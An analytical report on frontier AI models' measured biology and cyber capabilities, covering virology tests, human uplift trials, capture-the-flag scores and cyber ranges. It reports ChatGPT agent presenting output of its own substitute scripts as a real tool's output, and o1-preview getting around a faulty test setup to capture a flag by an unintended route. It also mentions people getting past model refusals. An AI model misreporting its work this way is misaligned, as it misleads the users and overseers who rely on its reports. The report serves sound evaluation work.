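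The clearest gain was on ten very hard questions that required a wide search of the scientific literature, for example to find a fact that appears in only one publication. ChatGPT agent got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in twenty. That probability may be somewhat higher, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 tended to miss, and o3's low average could partly be bad luck. This is decent evidence of a real gain, but it rests on very few questions.

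SecureBio's virologists also found that ChatGPT agent was better than its predecessors at citing obscure publications. It was less impressive with laboratory software. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's, as SecureBio had also seen o3 do. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution after a narrow gain in finding and combining published information. Most of the model's other biology scores were close to o3's.

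### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in April 2025, comes closest to a shared measure because several companies have used it. Its 322 questions describe virology experiments, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says the questions were meant to have answers that people could not find on the internet and that often depend on tacit knowledge. In the version Anthropic uses, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get credit for a question.

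Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. One wrong choice loses the whole mark for a question, so they may have known more than a fifth of the material. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, reports that o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the virologists.

The experts also worked under exam-like conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes expert baselines for biology tests in this format, in which people had 15 to 30 minutes per question. They could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, though a virologist working on a real problem would probably ask a colleague first.

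The table shows scores on the test over two years. The figures up to April 2025 come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks published scores, and the later ones come from Anthropic.

| Release | Model | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 19% |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 35% |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 44% |
| Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% |
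| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 57% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |

Among these models, o1 was the first to beat the experts' average, in December 2024. SecureBio published the test four months later, too late to give advance warning of that result.

The best score then rose by 25 points in the eleven months to April 2025, but by only about 4 points in the next ten months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, at the end of the slower period. Two months later, Anthropic reported 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9 points above Opus 4.6. That jump would have surprised a reader who had reasonably concluded at the end of 2025 that progress on the test was running out. But extending the fast early rise in a straight line would have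 given about 71% for April 2026, which is much too high.

With 322 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 2.8 points. The small differences between o3, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could be noise, though the rise to Mythos Preview is less likely to be. The scores also come from different testers. Anthropic reports the best result from several versions of each model, including helpful-only ones, and gives its models search tools for knowledge tests, so its scores may be somewhat high compared with o3's. Comparisons among Anthropic's models are more reliable, because the company says it left the test's implementation essentially unchanged.

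Some scores fell in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, so its lower score does not mean that the best available ability had declined. Anthropic also revised the Opus 4.8 results slightly after finding faulty tool calls in its tests. Mythos 5 scored 56%, about the same as Mythos Preview.

The same model can score very differently on similar tests. In July 2025 OpenAI tested models on 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, on which the average human score was 40%. Every model in the comparison beat that average, including GPT-4o. On the VCT, however, TakeoverBench lists GPT-4o at 19%, below the experts. Comparing GPT-4o's result on one test with o3's on the other would badly misstate the size of the improvement.

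The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a newer edition of the VCT, released in July 2026, and only its 107 text questions, so its results are not comparable with those in the table. It also covers a related SecureBio test on human pathogens, with 100 text questions. All 13 models compared on that test scored between 48.3% and 61%, while human experts scored 31%.

### Steady rises, steps and flat scores

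AISI's written biology questions are the best example of a steady rise, since AISI reports that models kept improving after they passed the experts. Scores on written troubleshooting also seem to have risen across successive models, and at a faster pace. Both tasks depend on recalling and applying published science. *Reasoning4Sciences* describes similar results from a study of 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, in which several models matched or beat experts on the biology parts of two widely used question sets.

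ProtocolQA scores jumped when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length, and VCT scores rose in several jumps with a long pause between them. Scores on AISI's image questions may follow a similar pattern, because the models went from far behind a PhD student to ahead of the experts within a short time. In each case, the average pace over two years would have been a poor guide to the next model's score.

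Scores on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge barely changed from GPT-4o to ChatGPT agent. A rise would have weakened one of OpenAI's main reassurances, its 2024 argument that models could not replace hands-on skill. But a multiple-choice test can measure only the part of that skill that people can put into words, and trials with human participants offer more direct evidence.

Scores on some of Anthropic's tests also stayed flat. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the lower thresholds on three of six computational biology tasks, the same three as earlier models. Anthropic dropped this test in April 2026 because of concerns about how it had specified and scored the tasks, so faults in the test may partly explain the lack of progress.

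Scores on Anthropic's two long virology tasks were flat near the top of the scale. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, they fell from 0.89 to 0.845 on the first task and rose from 0.88 to 0.912 on the second, by Anthropic's own figures, although the company wrote in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 had exceeded Sonnet 4.5 on both. In June 2026, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91. Anthropic attributed the lower score on the first task to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earn marks, and did not consider it a real loss of ability.

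Complete DNA design is the best candidate for a lasting weakness. Anthropic's test requires a design to assemble correctly and also meet a second requirement. In November 2025 every model could satisfy one requirement or the other, but none could satisfy both in the same design. Mythos Preview still could not do so reliably in April 2026. Two months later Mythos 5 produced working designs for 2 of the 10 targets under at least one version of the second requirement. By then models were far ahead of virologists on written questions, but they still failed most of the time when every part of a design had to be right.

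## Weighing trials that measure uplift in people

A model that outscores virologists on a written test may still be of little use to a beginner, who has to know what to ask, notice a wrong answer and carry out the advice. Uplift trials test the person and the model together. In trials of written work, models from 2023 gave almost no measured help, while later ones raised the odds of success roughly fourfold. But the largest laboratory trial, run in the summer of 2025, found no significant difference on its main outcome.

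### How a trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so that skill and motivation should be about equal in both groups. This works well in large trials but poorly in small ones. If 18 people are divided into two groups of nine, and four of them have substantial laboratory experience, those four split evenly only 42% of the time. Otherwise one group gets three or all four of them, and it will probably do better regardless of how much the model helps.

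People with and without the model do the same task, and graders mark the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The participants always know, which may affect how hard they try. If the comparison group also gets help from AI, for instance through search engine summaries, the model will look less useful than it is.

Finally, the researchers compare the two groups, preferably on one outcome they named in advance. If they compare 50 outcomes and test each at the usual 5% level, they should expect two or three "significant" differences by chance even if the model has no effect.

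### The first trials, on the models of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial at RAND, a US research organisation. Twelve three-person teams each had seven weeks to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Biology and security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

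Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means a gap at least this large would occur 64% of the time if the models had no effect. The twelve published scores give a rough 95% interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. This is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit.

A team's membership seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams with different backgrounds, all with model access. Two of them, whose members knew little about biology or AI, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around refusals, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, fewer experts scored its plan, and they did so without a discussion stage that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton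 and colleagues also attributed the team's biology score to careful reading of published papers rather than to the model. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the trial partly measured whether the models would answer.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared a week later and reported a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to a randomly chosen half of each group. Everyone did five written research tasks in a single session of up to five hours, and the graders did not know which answers came from people who had GPT-4.

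GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant allow up to 50 comparisons, and correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold for significance from a p-value of 0.05 to 0.001. The finding of no significant effect depended on this correction, since OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone.

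The trial could also have missed a fairly large effect. With 25 people on each side, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. After a correction for 50 comparisons, the difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. In men's height, where one standard deviation is roughly 7 centimetres, that would be a gap of about 8 centimetres between the group averages. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger could do much more harm.

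Experts gained more than students, but they had a helpful-only version of GPT-4, while the students had the ordinary one and spent a fair amount of time trying to get past its refusals. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 helps experts more.

Meta also ran a trial of written planning for its Llama 3 models in 2024 and reported no significant uplift.

### Anthropic's ratio and its limit

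Trials like these stayed rare among developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with running one. The comparison, which cites the Claude Opus 4 system card, probably leaves out earlier work by OpenAI and Meta.

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In the trial reported in May 2025, the control group averaged 25% ± 13 points, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13. Anthropic divides each model group's score by the control group's, which gives an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. For the earlier Claude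 3.7 Sonnet, the uplift was 1.53× after Deloitte updated its marking scheme.

Under limits Anthropic had set, an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5× or more would mean significant additional risk. The result for Opus 4 was below 2.8×, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's description of the trial does not say what "± 13" means. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much participants differed, or the standard error, which describes how uncertain the group's average is. It could also be half the width of a 95% interval around the average, which is 1.96 standard errors.

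Take the first possibility, with nine people in each group. The standard error of each average is 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. That is 6.9% of the Opus 4 score and 17.3% of the control score. For a ratio, these relative errors combine as

√(0.069² + 0.173²) ≈ 0.186

The 95% interval comes from dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.186), which is about 1.44. The rounded scores give a ratio of 2.52, so the interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. The table shows the same calculation for all three meanings.

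| If "± 13" is | Standard error of each average | 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation | 4.3 points | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| half of a 95% interval | 6.6 points | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| the standard error | 13 points | 0.8 to 7.5 |

The last row is unlikely, because a standard error of 13 points with nine people implies a standard deviation of 39 points. Scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 25 can vary that much only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or close to 100. The other two rows are plausible, and both of their intervals include 2.8. Those intervals are slightly too narrow, because the calculation uses a normal approximation that suits larger groups better.

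Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because Anthropic divides by its low score. If the controls had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, which is over the limit. In a group of nine, one participant scoring 27 points lower would have been enough to bring the average down by those 3 points.

Even if the true uplift had been exactly 2.8×, a trial of this size would have produced 2.52× or less about three times in ten, assuming the 13 points are a standard deviation. If they are half of a 95% interval, this would have happened somewhat more often. Anthropic would have needed more than 100 people in each group to tell 2.5× from 2.8× with any confidence.

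The same arithmetic weakens the more reassuring result, for Sonnet 4. On the first reading of the ± figures, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, well under the limit, but on the second it reaches 3.0. Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was weaker, including tests by Deloitte's specialists, but the people in the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model. A company that uses a trial to rule out a danger should compare the top of the interval with its limit, because the estimate itself can easily be too low.

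Measuring uplift as a ratio also caps how large it can be. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so once the control group had scored 25%, no model could have shown an uplift above 4×, and the trial could not have reached the 5× limit.

None of this makes the improvement itself doubtful. Opus 4 users scored 38 points higher than the controls, and even on the second reading the interval for that difference runs from about 20 to 56 points. But Anthropic reports that every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score of 63% did not mean a 63% chance of success.

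### Larger trials of written work

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9), and even the low end of that interval is a substantial effect.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. As in the bicycle example, the ratio of odds is larger than the ratio of success rates, and the gap between them depends on how well people did with the internet alone:

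| Success with the internet alone | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

If the interval is a 95% interval and each person wrote one protocol, its width implies that each group had at least about 130 people. Fewer people could have produced the same interval by writing several protocols each. Either way, the study included far more attempts than Anthropic's trial.

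*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, found an effect of similar size across eight sets of on-screen biology tasks. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with models could use several leading ones from early and mid-2025. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is also an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

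On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, novices without them 5%, and expert virologists 22%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and novices with models 25%. Models made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where people without them scored 58% and people with them 53%. Everyone in that task received the key scientific paper at the start, which the researchers think removed most of what a model could have added.

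This design is weaker than readers might expect of written trials from AISI's large, interval-based result. Ten people did all the question-based work, alternating between working with and without models rather than following a random order. The other 47 did the coding tasks, usually one each. Even if ten people answer hundreds of questions, their habits may not be typical. Still, the effect is large and appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks, so luck alone is a poor explanation.

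In many of the tests, the models scored higher on their own than novices did with the models' help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone got 49%, about twice the novices' score. The novices evidently rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. A written trial therefore measures both what the model can write and how well the user gets and uses its answers.

### The laboratory trial

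Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners with physical work in biology. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use the internet alone (76) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77). The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

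The participants worked alone in a real laboratory in Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks covered basic laboratory skills and the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The people assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

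Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That null result is compatible with models having cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by two and a half. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead of the group without models. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs imply that models would slightly more than double the success rate, which the interval does not exclude. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes would have only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

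The trial's results rule out the 27% success rate that people had forecast. The model group's rate was 5.2%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. Beginners using the best models of mid-2025 mostly could not do this work in eight weeks.

The other outcomes lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the model group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the model group did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. It does suggest that a large uplift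 on individual tasks was unlikely, which the main outcome alone could not show.

### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

A user can submit a protocol that a model wrote, but has to do the pipetting themselves. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People can probably learn to keep cells free of contamination, or to judge by eye whether they are healthy, more easily from a video than from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced of the models' value, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

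Wrong answers also matter more in a laboratory. A grader might take a few marks off for a wrong DNA sequence, but it makes a real experiment fail, and a beginner may not know why. In the cloning task, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The group using models made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

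Trials can also miss a real improvement because laboratory success depends on a chain of steps. In an invented example, a procedure has four steps that a model can explain and one that depends on manual skill. Without the model, a novice gets each of the four right 60% of the time and the manual step right 5% of the time. With the model, the four rise to 95% and the manual step stays at 5%. If each step earns equal credit, the average score is 49% without the model and 77% with it. The chance of completing the whole procedure is 0.6⁴ × 0.05, or 0.6%, without the model and 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or 4.1%, with it. The model makes success about six times as likely, yet a trial with 77 people in each group would expect about three successes with the model and either one or none without it, a difference that would not be statistically significant on any standard test.

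A written trial can make a person look nearly competent when one missing skill would stop them almost every time. In a laboratory trial, the result can be "no difference" even when a model has removed every obstacle except one. That help matters a great deal if a determined person could get past the last obstacle with practice or hired help.

Some evidence points to more practical benefit than the trial in Massachusetts found. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or more motivated people may have both asked more questions and worked harder. Hong and colleagues found no reliable link between use and success in cell culture, but many of their participants may have used the models poorly. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those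 with models never uploaded a photograph of their work.

The conditions were also easier than real life in some ways. The laboratory was already equipped, the cloning task was simplified, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous project. So the results are a poor guide to whether someone could do all of this alone, with or without a model.

### How long a result stays useful

Large trials take months to run and more months to publish. RAND's participants used models from the summer of 2023, and the results came out in January 2024. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its report is dated 18 February 2026. Its participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 before the report came out.

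Anthropic avoided the delay by testing Opus 4 before its release, but with groups of 8 to 10 people working for two days. Measuring the ratio precisely would have taken a hundred or more people per group, and that many are hard to recruit and supervise in the weeks before a launch. OpenAI said that most of the cost of its own trial came from security and the participants' time, and it was reluctant to expose more people than necessary to dangerous information.

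The delay weakens null results more than positive ones. If novices write much better protocols with a model from 2025, a more capable model from 2026 will probably help them at least as much, unless its safeguards block that help. A null result applies only to the models people used and their skill in using them, and both can improve before the trial is published. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

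## Comparing cyber results across model generations

A model can complete a hacking task by itself, so most cyber tests have no human participants and count the tasks the model completes. The best models succeeded at AISI's apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and half the time by late 2025. Success came later on simulated networks, which require many steps in a row. Models mostly failed at these until November 2025, and none finished AISI's 32-step network before April 2026.

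### AISI's levels of difficulty

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them.

| Level | Who could do the task |
|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical training, such as a data analyst, but little or no knowledge of security |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity, or a less-skilled hacker for hire |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years in the field, or a specialist in one part of it |
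| Expert | Someone with at least 10 years and deep knowledge of several areas |

These definitions come from the glossary of AISI's trends report. The report's summary describes apprentice-level tasks as needing less than one year of experience, but the glossary is probably the better guide because it covers all four levels in detail.

The apprentice success rate was still just over 10% in early 2024, so nearly all of the rise happened in the following twenty months or so. At the expert level, no model could complete a task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published a year later. One success on one task is enough to pass this milestone, so passing it doesn't show that any 2025 model could do expert work reliably.

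### Measuring ability as task length

AISI also reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR set out the method for software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Testers first work out how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

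chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the expert's time on a task, h is the model's horizon at 50% success, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is 60 minutes at 50% success but 15 minutes at 80%, so a reader has to check that two horizons use the same success rate before comparing them.

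At 50% success, the horizon on AISI's cyber tasks rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI based the task lengths on experts' estimates, and put the doubling time at roughly eight months. The doubling time between two horizons is

doubling time = months between them ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

A rise from exactly 10 to 60 minutes over 29 months would mean a doubling every 11 months. Doubling every eight months would require a larger rise, such as from 6 minutes to 75. AISI calls eight months an estimated upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

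METR's software results show how much the estimated rate of progress depends on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubled every 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025, and every 172 days for models from 2023 to 2025 on a narrower set of tasks. Using only 2024 models, the estimate is about three months, but there is too little data for a reliable forecast.

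AISI saw a similar rise in its software tests. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Cyber ability therefore seems to have grown as part of a broader improvement in long computer tasks. That would make it harder for developers to limit hacking skills without also limiting ordinary programming skills.

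### OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores

OpenAI divides its capture-the-flag challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. In August 2024 it reported that GPT-4o solved 19%, 0% and 1% of them respectively, with ten attempts at each challenge. A month later, with twelve attempts, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7%, 0% and 2.5%, and the final version solved 43.0%, 0% and 7.3%. OpenAI noted in the same system card that the professional score nearly tripled between these two versions.

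Oddly, models did better on professional challenges than on collegiate ones. OpenAI explains that the professional set was much larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers hadn't foreseen. In one attempt, a fault in the test system stopped the target from starting. o1-preview worked around it and got the flag without exploiting the vulnerability the challenge was meant to test. A captured flag is therefore weaker evidence of a particular hacking skill than it seems, though a shortcut would serve a real attacker just as well.

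The table shows the scores at the professional level. The last two are probably professional scores, but OpenAI does not state the level.

| Date | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 1% | 2024 challenges, 10 attempts |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview, near-final | 2.5% | 2024 challenges, 12 attempts |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview, final | 7.3% | 2024 challenges, 12 attempts |
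| Apr 2025 | o3 | 59% | Set in use before July 2025, 12 attempts |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 27% | Rebuilt set, 12 attempts |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% | Professional challenges only, 12 attempts, longer working memory |

A change in the test explains why scores halved between April and August 2025, before almost tripling by November. In July OpenAI rebuilt the set with more recent challenges and without tasks that were trivial or tested little of value, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on it. If that is a relative drop, o3's 59% would become 30–41%. OpenAI reran o3 on the new set and reported in August that it still had the highest professional score, slightly ahead of newer models including GPT-5. On the same set of challenges, then, ability hardly changed between April and August.

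OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports a rise from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, in November. It does not name the set of challenges used. The 76% is probably a score on professional challenges, because OpenAI's November *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) covers only those.

Two features of the test affect how much a gain of 49 points means. The first is how OpenAI counts successes. It runs each challenge 16 times and reports pass@12. Under the usual formula, the chance that 12 runs drawn from the 16 include at least one success is

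pass@12 = 1 − C(16 − c, 12) ÷ C(16, 12)

where c is the number of successful runs and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A challenge that the model never solves scores 0%. If the model solves it once in 16 runs, it scores 75%, and two successes give 95%. A model that went from never solving half of the challenges to solving each of them once would gain about 37 points while still failing at them nearly all the time.

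The test set-up also changed. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, and hacking tools produce a lot of text. When its window fills up, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can condense its earlier work and continue, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows in the tests, and describes the model's ability to keep working on long tasks as one of the main causes of the higher scores.

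OpenAI also measured reliability with CVE-Bench, a public test on real flaws in web applications, counting only single attempts. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did significantly better than earlier models on this test too, so retries can't explain all of its improvement. OpenAI still judged the model too inconsistent for a High cyber rating, but expected later models to reach that level soon.

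### What outside testers found in the same models

Pattern Labs, later renamed Irregular, tested the same models on its own challenges. OpenAI published the first set of results in August 2025 and the other two in November, after some harder challenges had been added.

| Published | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 4 |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 1 of 6 |
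| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 17 of 18 | 9 of 17 | 0 of 6 |

On these challenges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was no better than GPT-5 and perhaps slightly worse. Irregular had the compaction software but little time to experiment with it, so the model's scores may be too low. The disagreement was in the opposite direction in August, when Pattern Labs found that GPT-5 completed several challenges that o3 had failed, while OpenAI's own challenges showed no improvement over o3.

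METR's tests on software tasks suggest a modest gain. According to OpenAI's November card, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 (uncertainty range 65 to 270 minutes) and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (75 to 350 minutes). That is a 20% increase, but the ranges largely overlap. METR also tried compaction and did not find that it helped significantly in the time available.

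The jump from 27% to 76% is probably a real gain for the complete system that OpenAI tested. Much of it seems to come from the system's ability to keep working over long runs, and the outside results show little sign of a similar gain in skill at each step. This distinction may not matter to an attacker, who could use that persistence too.

### From single challenges to whole networks

A capture-the-flag challenge leaves out most of the planning in a real attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing cyber tests for lacking a systematic account of an attack's phases. Its approach, developed at Google DeepMind, examines the whole attack chain so that defenders can see where protection would help most.

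Cyber ranges test more of the attack chain, and a model with a high success rate on single steps still does not get very far through one. For example, suppose a range has 32 steps and a model has the same chance of getting through each one, including any retries.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model could score close to perfect on individual steps and still almost never finish the whole sequence. Improving by a few percentage points per step would then take it from rarely finishing to finishing most of the time.

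AISI's results from 2025 fit this pattern. It published scores for only the first three flags in its nine-flag range. It also tested each flag in isolation, so a model didn't have to find the first one to attempt the second. Models increasingly found the easiest flag, but even under these easier conditions they had low success rates on the other two.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a test built from complete attack scenarios, describes the same weakness. Models often did well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors.

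OpenAI introduced its own range in April 2025, and its results over the rest of that year show that a model with a failing score may still succeed with more help. In July the range had two scenarios, one imitating the network of a small online shop and the other a much simpler exercise with two machines. o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent failed both, even when OpenAI gave them a rough plan. All three solved both with high accuracy when OpenAI gave them part of the solution code.

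In August OpenAI raised the number of scenarios to five and the number of attempts at the simpler ones from 16 to 30. ChatGPT agent solved the two-machine exercise once in 30 attempts, after failing all 16 in July. This isn't evidence of improvement, because a model with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time.

GPT-5 solved none of the five scenarios without help. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini solved the two-machine exercise twice in 30 attempts, and when given a rough plan, it became the first model to solve the online shop scenario. OpenAI thinks the smaller model probably did better because it typically worked longer before stopping.

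In November OpenAI went back to 16 attempts and marked each scenario as a pass or a fail. Four models had results on the same four scenarios. GPT-5 passed none of them, GPT-5.1 passed one, GPT-5-Codex passed two and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four, including the online shop. Of four new scenarios, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two, partly completed a third and failed the most complex one.

Tests in which models were given help provided better warning than tests without it. In the online shop scenario, models needed part of the solution code in July and only a rough plan in August, and in November a model succeeded without either. Every earlier model had scored zero unaided. But OpenAI stopped providing partial code in August because it made the task too easy, and it reported no results with hints in November. The November card therefore shows which scenario GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed but not how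 close it came.

Passing these ranges still falls well short of successfully attacking a protected company. OpenAI notes that its scenarios have no defenders or monitoring to interrupt the model, and fewer distractions than a network people have used for years. Its Safety Advisory Group recommended harder cyber tests and faster work on safeguards.

### The faster trend of 2026

In February 2026 AISI revised its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, but it didn't publish the new estimate until May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Until then, outsiders had only the 8-month figure from the December report. With a doubling every 8 months, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year and 8-fold in two. With a doubling every 4.7 months, it grows nearly 6-fold in a year and 34-fold in two.

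The new estimate covers the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the chart in the December report begins in early 2023. Leaving out the earlier years may account for part of the change. AISI also switched its main measure from 50% to 80% success, but this switch probably matters less, because its November estimate was 8 months at both levels.

By then AISI had timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks, but it still relied on estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. With any single model left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period, which supports the faster pace.

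Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon in September 2025, the slower trend would reach just under 30 minutes by April 2026, and the faster one about 40 minutes. AISI's suite has six tasks that take an expert eight to twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

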